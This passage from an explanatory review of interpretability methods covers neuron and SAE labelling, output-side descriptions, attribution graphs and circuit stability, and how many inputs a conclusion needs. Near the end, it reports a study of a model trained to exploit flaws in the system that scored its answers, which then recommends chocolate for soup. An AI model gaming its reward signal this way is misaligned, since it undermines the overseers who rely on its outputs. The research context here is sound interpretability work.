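| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Random labels scored 0.51 on both tests, so the labels for Llama's neurons contained very little information. Labels for latents in an SAE with random weights scored about the same, at 0.55 and 0.54.

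Two meanings per neuron would not explain scores this low. If a neuron's firings split evenly between two meanings and the label describes one of them perfectly, the label would match half of the activating passages and none of the non-activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75. Even with ten equally common meanings, the score would be 0.55. Either these neurons fire on very many different things, or the explainer's labels usually failed to describe even one of their meanings.

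The second possibility has some support, because Choi and colleagues' more thorough method produced informative labels for many neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model.

### Grouping a neuron's firings into modes

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported much better results for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model splits each MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

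The study groups a neuron's firings by their role in the model's computation. For each firing, the researchers trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the result. They then cluster firings with similar connections, and each cluster is a mode. For example, a neuron might fire just before surnames in both football reports and court records. Even across these different topics, the firings could belong to one mode if the same later neurons use them to predict a surname.

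Most neurons in the study had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The rest had a few. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare tornado mode, though the two words have little in common besides their spelling. The label "Colorado" would score well on most tests because a typical sample of firings could easily contain no tornadoes, but it would mislead anyone who saw the neuron fire on a weather report.

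Cammarata gives rough figures from preliminary audits of a different model, Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, OpenAI's project found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how strong a firing must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its firings that seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it covered only the text before the firing. A neuron can therefore seem to have several meanings because its description covers only its triggers and leaves out its effect.

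### What the Goodfire figures measure

The study's abstract gives three main figures, each with conditions that matter for labels.

When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, that would lower the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about 6%. This suggests that labels can leave out most weak firings and still cover most of what the model uses. But the increase is an average, so a particular weak firing could still matter on a particular input.

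A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the comparison passages were random text, which is an easy test. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, labels for SAE latents did much worse on near misses, and labels for neurons may too.

The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if removing a neuron adds 0.010 to the loss and a simulation could recover at most 0.008, a score of 73% means that the simulation recovered about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. This test is more demanding than a correlation because a mistake counts for more when the model depends on the activation.

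A model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that activates the neurons, but it does not show that they identify everything that does.

These figures do not directly contradict Paulo and colleagues' scores, because Goodfire used agents that ran experiments and wrote descriptions that could cover several modes, while Paulo and colleagues' explainer wrote one short label from a fixed set of examples. Settling whether neurons or latents are easier to label would require using the same explainer, budget and test passages for both. Arora and colleagues compare sparsity rather than labels. They found that neurons do as well as SAEs, which led them to build a tool that traces circuits directly through neurons.

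### Would the results hold for other neurons and other text?

The model is sparse, but less so than the 92.2% suggests, because that figure covers only part of each layer (inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that handled each token, but every token also passes through a shared expert, which the test left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. If all of these neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

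The same post applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if every neuron had an excellent label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one token.

The choice of text is another concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters, a forum user, argues that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the prompts and documents behind them. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so labels need to work on unfamiliar text. The post asks what the dataset contained and lists kinds of text to test:

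- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- strings of random words
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave erratically
- system prompts and similar documents that training gives special emphasis
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The post contains no experiments, so it does not show that the labels fail on any of these. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found that directions in BERT seemed to have different meanings in different corpora, and a mode that only jailbreaks activate would not appear in a corpus without them. Until someone runs such tests, the 95% and 73% are best read as results for text similar to Goodfire's.

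### Many triggers, one output

A neuron can respond to any number of unrelated inputs, but it can only add multiples of one fixed vector, *w*, to the residual stream. Its activation determines the size and sign of the multiple.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses this fact to reconsider polysemanticity. It describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, but the label that Choi and colleagues' automated method produced for it does not mention John.

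The sign of the activation also matters. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. This neuron's activation is always negative when the gate is open, so it adds −*w*. Someone who looked up the tokens that *w* promotes and forgot the sign would get the effect backwards.

The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its triggers, and an accurate label for them would need to contain an "or", but its output has one simple meaning. Grouping by computational role might produce one mode or two, depending on how much weight it gives to the earlier neurons that drive this one.

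Shone and Dunlap also looked for neurons whose output mixes concepts, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on many unrelated inputs. If the result holds generally, labels for what neurons add should be much simpler than labels for what triggers them.

### Labels from the output side

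Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to label a feature by its effects.

The first, vocabulary projection, needs no text. Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It gets these scores by multiplying the final vector by a grid of weights, W_U. Vocabulary projection applies the same step directly to the feature's vector *v*:

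w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step, and *w* is the list of scores, one per token. In the toy model from earlier, the latent's decoder direction was (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the row of W_U for "ship" is (2, 3, 1), and we ignore the rescaling, the token's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. If the row for "desert" is (−3, −1, 0), that token's score is −2.6, so the latent promotes "ship" and suppresses "desert". GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens.

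The second method, token change, is an intervention. The researchers run the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, set the feature to a high value, and run the model again. They average the change in each token's logit over all positions and prompts, then give the explainer the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

Vocabulary projection takes less compute, but it leaves out everything that later layers do with the vector. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it described effects less well in early layers, which have more layers after them. Both methods also depend on the vocabulary, so they work poorly for features that are hard to express in words, such as a token's position in a passage.

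Liu and Deng (2026) make a similar comparison in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, using only weights. An SAE latent's encoder reads from the residual stream and its decoder writes to it, so they projected the encoder onto the input tokens and the decoder onto the output tokens. They then counted the latents whose top tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers had coherent output groups, but over half did in the last layers. Coherent input groups were common early on and nearly disappeared after the first third of the model.

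Gemma 2 did not show this split. It uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, so an early latent's "promoted" tokens may just be the tokens that trigger it. A vocabulary projection for such a latent could look convincing without showing what the latent does.

Liu and Deng tested their output groups by setting latents to zero. They compared pairs of comparable latents, one with a coherent group and one without. Removing the latent with a coherent group changed the logit of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for latents with a coherent group and between 0.02 and 0.13 for those without. They measured each latent only on the prompt that activated it most, so the typical effect could be much smaller.

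Some effects do not appear in either list of tokens. A latent can change which earlier positions the next attention layer draws information from, which may greatly alter the output without promoting any particular word.

### How to test an output label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether a label describes a feature's effect on the subject model's output. They amplify the feature while the model continues short prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge reads the label and the three sets of text, then picks the set that best matches the label, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

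The test for triggers is fairly lenient. A language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first group has a higher average activation. Labels based on the examples that activate the feature most usually did best on this test, while labels from vocabulary projection or token change usually did best on the output test. The differences reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests, and for Gemma 2 it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

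Paulo and colleagues' intervention scoring measures something similar without a multiple-choice question. The score is the average increase in the log probability of the label when a scorer reads text from the altered model:

S = average over prompts of [log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)]

Here *z* is the label, *i* is text that the subject model generates with the feature amplified, and *g* is text that it generates normally from the same prompt. Suppose the label is "reputation", and the scorer assigns it a probability of 0.02 given the altered text and 0.005 given the normal text. That prompt contributes ln(0.02/0.005) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

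A strong enough intervention would make the model repeat one word, which any scorer could label easily. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they move the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values *p* to new values *p′*:

σ = average of Σ p′ ln(p′/p)

For example, if only two tokens are possible and the intervention moves their probabilities from 50% each to 80% and 20%, the sum is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The researchers adjusted each feature's amplification until σ was close to a chosen target. They used 10 prompts to write each label and 30 others to score it, and the model generated up to eight tokens after each prompt.

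One latent in Gemma 2 9B is easier to describe by its effect than by its triggers. Amplifying it makes the model write words about reputation. It fires in places where such a word is likely to come next, but those places have little else in common, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. To describe its triggers properly, an explainer would have to work out much of what the model does to predict the next word.

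Across the latents in that layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some latents with poor trigger labels have effects that are easy to describe. But the correlation is too weak for a low fuzzing score to identify these latents. Paulo and colleagues found little correlation in the early layers or the last one.

A label such as "promotes reputation" can also be true at the tested strength and false at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Hewitt trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards one task on their own, but towards an unrelated task when added together. These vectors were deliberately trained, so they do not show that ordinary features behave this way.

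### When the two labels disagree

A trigger label predicts which new inputs will activate a feature. An output label predicts what will change if somebody amplifies it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two for 100 SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, using only labels that had passed the relevant tests:

| Relation between trigger label and output label | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different parts of a larger meaning | 23% |
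| The output label is a more general version | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One feature fires on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it pushes the model's output towards the concept of war. A label based only on the feature's triggers or only on its effect would be misleading. Together, the triggers and the effect suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

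Output labels can also help to find triggers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from the tokens associated with each one. Among the latents in the residual stream, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with 9% in MLP layers. In about three-quarters of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that begins every text. So these latents can fire, but the test gives little evidence about whether they ever do so in ordinary writing.

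Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that labels both ends of a latent and the connection between them. It revises the three descriptions for up to ten rounds, and each has its own test:

1. The trigger label has to predict activations on new prompts and exclude close alternatives.
2. The output label has to cover the tokens that an intervention promotes, with a penalty for covering those it suppresses.
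3. A judge rates the description of the connection from 1 to 5, using evidence from both ends.

Suppose an intervention raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "run" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The label "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. "Words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

On 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B, the agent's output labels averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for token change. Its trigger labels averaged 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE*. The agent had an advantage in these comparisons because it could revise its labels in response to the same scores. It also used about 157 times as many language-model tokens per latent as token change did.

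Liu and colleagues then examined 215 latents for which both labels had passed. The two ends had the same core meaning for only 29.3% of them. Another 63.7% had different meanings with a recognisable link, and 7% had no established link. These are some of the cases:

| Triggers | Promoted words | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | Same meaning |
| Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | Linked |
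| Currencies | "Somalia", "Iraqi", "Mexican" | Linked |
| The word "alone" | "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" | Linked |
| The word "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" | No established link |

The 63.7% figure depends on how readily a judge finds connections. Some people would call tourism and Malibu the same topic, while the link between "alone" and "disgusting" is less obvious. Pairing each latent's triggers with words promoted by other latents would show how often the judge finds links by chance. The judge's ratings agreed well with two human researchers' ratings on a sample of 40 latents, though people can also see connections that the model does not use.

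Whatever the exact share, a label that describes a feature's triggers does not reliably predict what the feature will do, and Huang and colleagues' interventions on GPT-2 XL's neurons suggested the same. Someone who amplified the currency latent to make a model discuss exchange rates might get a list of countries. It is just as easy to go wrong when inferring a feature's triggers from its effects. A person who knew only that the neuron in Llama adds "John" could not predict that it would be active for a password cracker.

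Selecting neurons by both their triggers and what they add to the output seems to work reasonably well in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. At steering the model, they did about as well as trained methods.

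## What an attribution on a single input can and cannot show

A label describes how a feature behaves across many inputs, while an attribution addresses a narrower question, such as which features led a model to one particular answer. Establishing a feature's general role takes much more evidence than an attribution on a single input.

### Two attributions

The most direct attribution is the removal effect. Let F be an output of the model, such as the logit of its answer, and let *a* be the feature's activation on the input. Then

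removal effect = F(a) − F(0)

where F(0) is the output when an intervention sets the activation to zero and leaves everything else about the input alone. Each feature needs its own run of the model, so measuring every neuron in GPT-2 XL this way would take 307,200 extra runs for a single input.

Activation times gradient is a much cheaper estimate:

attribution = a × ∂F/∂a

The gradient, ∂F/∂a, is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. If the activation is 5 and the gradient is 0.3, the attribution is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every feature at once. This estimate of the effect of removing the feature is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation falls to zero, but it can be far off otherwise.

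Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between zero and the actual activation. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes to compute the average. With enough points, the attribution for a single feature matches the effect of removing it.

Researchers can set an activation to zero, but they also replace it with its average or with its value on another prompt (activation patching). For example, Arora and colleagues compare "The parents", which calls for "are", with "The parent", which calls for "is". A feature that responds equally to both words has no effect in this comparison, even if setting it to zero would ruin the model's answer. An attribution therefore has a definite meaning only if the comparison is stated.

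### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph combines many attributions into a map of how features affected one another, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose sparse features stand in for the model's MLPs.
2. Run the model on one prompt, hold its attention patterns fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's.
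3. Calculate the strength of the connection from each active feature *s* to each later feature or output *t*.
4. Discard the features and connections that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

The strength of a connection is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of *s*, and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes from *s* to *t* on this prompt. This is activation times gradient again, because w(s→t) is the gradient in the simplified model. Suppose two features feed into a third. If their activations are 4 and 3 and their weights are 0.5 and −0.2, they contribute 2 and −0.6, for a total of 1.4.

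In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The attribution graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word.

An attribution graph uses the error terms and attention patterns from one prompt, so its activations and weights can both change on another. Ameisen and colleagues would like to find connections that hold on every input, and describe their graphs as only "locally valid". Even on the original prompt, a graph is a hypothesis about the real model. When the researchers removed features from the real model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects predicted from the graphs. The original graphs did not explain why attention moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath,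 Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain this.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their published examples "existence proofs" and a biased sample. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but do not guarantee it. A check by Ameisen and colleagues, who wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, supports this caution. A graph of any one of these prompts might contain a feature that seems to mean "say 'during'", but that feature would be inactive on at least one of the others.

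### Decisive on one input, irrelevant on another

Even a perfectly accurate attribution can give the wrong idea of a feature's role. Suppose a model has two features with activations *a* and *b*, and its output is max(a, b), the larger of the two:

| Input (a, b) | Output | Activation times gradient for *a* | Removal effect of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.9) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
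| (1, 1) | 1 | Undefined | 0 |
| (0.9, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On (1, 0), removing *a* lowers the output from 1 to 0, so *a* looks decisive. On (1, 1), removing *a* leaves the output at 1 because *b* is still present, so *a* looks irrelevant. Neither result shows that either feature alone is enough to produce a 1. Removing both features on (1, 1) would lower the output to 0, which would show that the model needs at least one of them.

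The gradient can be misleading at an input such as (1, 0.9). Small changes in *a* change the output by the same amount, so the attribution to *a* is 1. But once *a* falls below 0.9, the output depends on *b* instead, so removing *a* completely lowers the output by only 0.1.

In real models, several features often support the same answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, both features specific to Jordan and more general features for naming a sport supported the answer "basketball". They found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prefers steering to removal, because removing one latent understates its role when others carry the same information. But steering can push a model into states that ordinary text would not produce.

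### From one input to a general role

Suppose a feature has a large attribution on one input, and somebody concludes that it generally promotes a certain kind of output in response to a certain property of the text. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The attribution is accurate on this input.
2. The effect comes from the named property and not from another property of the input.
3. The effect recurs on other inputs.
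4. Nobody chose the input because of its result.

### Is the attribution accurate?

Researchers often choose features whose activations track a behaviour across prompts, then intervene on them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether this tracking predicts the effects of interventions. They removed individual latents from four language models and compared the results with two predictions, one from activation times gradient and one from a probe that regressed the output on the latent's activation. When removal changed the output, activation times gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

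The probe seems worse than a coin toss partly because it read only the last token. Many latents fired only on earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

The gradient also did better at identifying the latent with the largest response to steering, ranking it first in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with one for the probe and three for another score based only on activations. But the gradient is less reliable for large interventions. When latents were steered at five times their maximum observed activation, most effects differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted size.

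An intervention can also fail for technical reasons. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, describes steering code that always pushed features in the positive direction. In one test model, the feature pointed the other way, so a ReLU clipped the result and the measured effect was exactly zero. The audit also compares the change in the intended output with the average change in the other outputs, because an intervention that disturbs everything equally is poor evidence that a feature has a specific role.

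Some attribution methods rely on random sampling, so their results can change even on the same input. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran SHAP, LIME and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 inputs from each of four datasets. With one type of classifier, SHAP gave practically identical scores every time on two datasets, while LIME and especially DiCE were less stable. Activation times gradient involves no random sampling, so its score is repeatable, but the score can still be wrong, as it is on the input (1, 0.9).

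Similar doubts arose earlier about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced classifiers' learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps made with Guided Backpropagation hardly did. Maps that multiplied the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, because the outline came from the input. Similarly, a feature may get a large attribution mostly because its activation is large.

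*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the data. On tasks designed to avoid this dependence, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. So a method that fails the checks on one set of images may still be reliable in general.

### Which property caused the effect?

An accurate attribution may still fit several descriptions of a feature. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. On the prompt "36+59=", both labels imply that the feature will fire and that removing it will make the answer 95 less likely.

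A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence favours one label over another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | label 1) / P(evidence | label 2)

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose each label is 95% reliable when it predicts that the feature will fire, and allows a 5% chance of firing when it predicts silence:

| Prompt | Chance of firing if the label is "sum ends in 5" | Chance of firing if the label is "6 plus 9" | Ratio if it fires | Ratio if it is silent |
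|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36+59= | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| 37+58= | 95% | 5% | 19 for "sum ends in 5" | 19 for "6 plus 9" |

If the feature fires on "36+59=", the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. Forty more prompts of the same kind, such as "26+49=", would not change the odds either, because each would also have a ratio of 1.

The prompt "37+58=" can distinguish between the labels because it has the same sum as the other prompt, but the numbers being added end in different digits. The two prompts form a minimal pair, like the contrastive pair about cups and chairs. If the labels were equally likely beforehand and the feature does not activate on "37+58=", the odds become 19 to 1 in favor of "6 plus 9", a probability of 95%.

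The ratio compares only the labels somebody has thought of. A feature for the number 59 would also fire on "36+59=" but not on "37+58=". Testing "26+69=", which keeps the final digits and the sum but removes the 59, would distinguish that label from "6 plus 9".

Minimal pairs can also test a feature's effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features that seemed to represent Texas, and a matching group for California when they changed "Dallas" to "Oakland". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model might also have stopped it from answering "Austin", but would rarely have made it name the capital of California.

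A feature that responds to single words can easily be mistaken for one that responds to a more abstract property. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the supposed reasoning features mentioned earlier, which were much more active on written reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, between 45% and 90% of these candidates fired when the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with them into text without reasoning.

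For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote text that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it no longer activated them. No feature passed every test. Ma and colleagues set a strict standard, and they tried several ways of inserting tokens and counted the strongest effect, which makes features look more dependent on single words. But the paraphrases are good evidence against the label "reasoning", because they kept the reasoning and still didn't activate the features.

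### Does the effect recur?

The size of a feature's effect can vary a lot even among very similar inputs. Some of the best evidence comes from circuit discovery. Researchers score the connections inside a model on many inputs, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections as the "circuit" for a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 Small by giving each connection the value it had on an altered prompt. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. For EAP, a fast estimate that uses gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

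If the effects were normally distributed, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 would mean that about 2% of inputs had an effect in the opposite direction to the average. A coefficient of 1 would raise that to 16%. An exact measurement on one input would therefore usually match the direction of the average effect but could differ a lot from it in size. A gradient estimate would be less reliable on both.

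Averaging over a dataset helps, but it does not guarantee a stable circuit. Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that uses integrated gradients. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The average was 0.561, about what two circuits of 100 connections each would score if they shared 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

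Changing the settings sometimes made a bigger difference. On a task about comparing years, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct that shared only three connections. Yet the circuits matched the full model's answers about equally often, each disagreeing on about 20% of inputs. The model may have more than one way to compute the same answer, as in the max example, although Méloux and colleagues note that noise in the estimates could also explain such differences.

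Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that a better scoring method can reduce the instability caused by resampling. Prompt wording is a harder problem. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 Small matched verbs to their subjects. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. One circuit promoted plural verbs on one sentence but singular verbs when they used it on another.

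Méloux and colleagues got a more encouraging result from paraphrased prompts, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. However, they left the verb task out of that test and compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

Not all variation between inputs is a sign of trouble. Wu and colleagues measure how badly a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour with

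unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect)|

If the full model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.46, the gap is 0.04 and the unfaithfulness is 0.08. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is the same but the unfaithfulness is 4. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme scores came from inputs on which the full model's effect was close to zero. A very high score on one input may therefore result from dividing by a very small number.

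### Did somebody choose the input for its result?

A large attribution on one input is much weaker evidence if someone searched through many inputs to find it. Suppose a feature has no consistent effect on an output, but its attribution is large on 1% of inputs by chance. Someone who tries 200 inputs has an 87% chance of finding at least one large attribution (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

Searching many inputs for a strong example also exaggerates real effects. If a feature's average effect is 0.2 and the standard deviation across inputs is 0.1, the largest effect among 100 inputs will typically be about 0.45, more than twice the average. Publishing only that example makes the feature look much more important than it usually is.

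Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they chose one example using a rule they wrote after seeing their overall results, and it was the only example that met the rule. Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based score ranked first hardly changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The example illustrates well how a ranking can fail, but it cannot show how often. The single-latent removals behind the 91% to 97% figures are better evidence of how often rankings fail, because the researchers planned them in advance.

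Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing inputs before looking at the results, or by testing a finding on new inputs. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of interventions. This stopped the results from influencing the labels, but it did not make the prompts a representative sample.

### What one input can prove

A single input can refute a claim that something always happens, provided the claim covers that input and the measurement is accurate. In the max example, (1, 1) proves that removing *a* does not always change the output, no matter how many inputs like (1, 0) someone has collected. One counterexample is much weaker evidence against a claim that something usually happens.

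A single input can also prove that something sometimes happens. The input (1, 0) proves that *a* can determine the output, even if someone tried a thousand other inputs first. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" were already active before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet. When they suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is strong evidence that the model can plan a rhyme in advance. To learn how often it does so, they had to look at more poems, and they found features for planned words in about half of them.

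Explaining why a model gave a particular answer concerns only one input, so a feature's effect does not have to recur on others. For example, an engineer may need to know which features caused a model to refuse a particular harmless request. The attribution still has to be accurate, and there may be more than one correct answer. On the input (1, 1), either feature is enough to produce the output, so neither is necessary.

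A feature with a small attribution can still affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, including a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, features related to the scoring system's flaws contributed only weakly, less than other recipe features did. Yet steering against the flaw-related features changed the answer to "vegetables".

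Explanations of single answers also depend on labels, which are general claims about what features respond to. According to Lindsey and colleagues, one of the Texas features active on the Dallas prompt fires on text about law and government in Texas. The Dallas prompt can show that this feature helped produce "Austin", but researchers needed other text to discover the feature's connection to law.

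## How many inputs a conclusion needs

A few more prompts about state capitals would not have revealed the Texas feature's connection to law. How much a set of inputs can establish depends on how many there are and how they were chosen. The effect of size is easier to calculate, because simple formulas apply when the inputs are independent random draws from a stated population.

### The arithmetic of random draws

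Suppose a latent fires on all of *n* random inputs that match its label. If the true rate of exceptions is *e*, the chance of meeting none is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest *e* for which this chance is still 5% is the 95% upper confidence bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Inputs without an exception | Upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

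A label that succeeds on five inputs in a row could still fail almost half the time, since the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 45%. For larger samples with no failures, this bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of inputs tested.

When some inputs are exceptions, the result needs a limit on both sides. A standard choice is the Wilson interval. If a share *s* of the inputs are successes, it runs between

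[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. A score of 8 out of 10 has an interval of about 49% to 94%, so it hardly rules out guessing. For 80 out of 100 the interval is 71% to 87%, and for 800 out of 1,000 it is 77% to 82%. Each tenfold increase in inputs cuts the width to roughly a third.

A similar calculation gives the chance of missing a rare meaning, such as the Colorado neuron's tornado mode. If a meaning accounts for 5% of a feature's firings, ten random examples will all miss it 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and 40 examples will miss it 13% of the time. A 95% chance of including it at least once requires 59 examples, or 299 if the meaning accounts for only 1% of firings. An explainer can easily ignore one odd example among 59, and a 95% chance of including at least two requires 93 examples at the 5% rate.

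Some scores are not a count of successes, such as the share of a model's normal behaviour that an intervention restores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a cautious rule for any score between 0 and 1. To estimate the average to within ±ε with confidence 1 − δ, use at least

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

inputs. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738.

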